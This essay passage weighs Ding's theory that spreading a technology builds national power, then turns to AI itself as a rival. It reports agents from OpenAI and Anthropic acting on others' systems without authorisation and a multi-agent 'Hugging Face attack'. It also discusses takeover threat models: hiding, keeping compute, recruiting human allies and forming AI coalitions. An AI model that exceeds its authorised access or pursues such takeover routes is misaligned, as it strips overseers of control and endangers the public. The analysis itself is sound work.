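Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power relative to others by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economy, rather than by inventing it.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, and to colleges that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, but Japan's economy did not overtake that of the United States. Ding attributes this to the wider use of computers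 in the United States. Other causes may have mattered as much, including the collapse of Japanese property and share prices after 1990.

If Ding is right, a seven-month lead on an index matters less than whether a country's factories, hospitals and ministries use AI well. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would then also delay the leader's gain in power. But Ding's argument is about economic strength built up over decades, whereas the atomic bomb changed the military balance without first spreading through American industry. The argument might also apply less to AI, because the countries Ding studied needed many trained people to put a technology to use, and AI that could do those people's jobs would reduce that need.

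### When the AI itself is the rival

An AI, rather than a company or a country, might hold the advantage. Comparisons with fire don't help us judge this danger, because fire doesn't pursue goals.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had acted on other organisations' real systems without authorisation, which confirms that agents sometimes exceed the limits people set. To take power, an AI would have to do much more: stay hidden or survive being discovered, keep enough computers running without its developer's help, obtain money and equipment, and hold out against governments. The reported agents depended on computers that their developers controlled, and the developers could stop them. No developer has reported an AI that could do all of this.

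Grace doubts that a somewhat superhuman AI could take over by itself. In an essay for AI Impacts, she notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. People may also deny AI the money, rights and trust that let a person draw on what a whole society knows and can do. Her argument is strongest against a single system. A developer that ran a hundred thousand copies would have something closer to a society, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would absorb information and coordinate better than people.

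Bostrom gave reasons an AI might use an advantage that a government would leave unused. Dialogue Review explains that states rarely risk everything for a modest gain, and that human conspirators have to fear betrayal by their own side. An AI might face neither constraint. But it might also be limited in similar ways, since it need not like gambles, and AI agents working on separate tasks can have conflicting aims.

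An AI might also have human allies. Several commenters on Grace's notes discussed Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each overthrew an American empire after arriving with only a few hundred Spaniards. Others answered that smallpox had weakened the empires and that the rulers' local enemies supplied many of the troops. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies, for example by advising one side in a war and ending up in charge. These conquests are better evidence for a takeover by a small group than anything in the history of fire. But the Spaniards conquered only parts of the world, and they carried diseases they did not understand or plan to spread.

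Small gaps between companies may not protect people from a takeover by AI systems. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems forming a coalition and seizing control together. No system would need a large lead to do this, and several nearly equal systems would make a stronger coalition than one leader with weak followers. They would have to find a common aim and trust one another. The agents that worked together in the Hugging Face attack all belonged to OpenAI, so the incident does not show whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.
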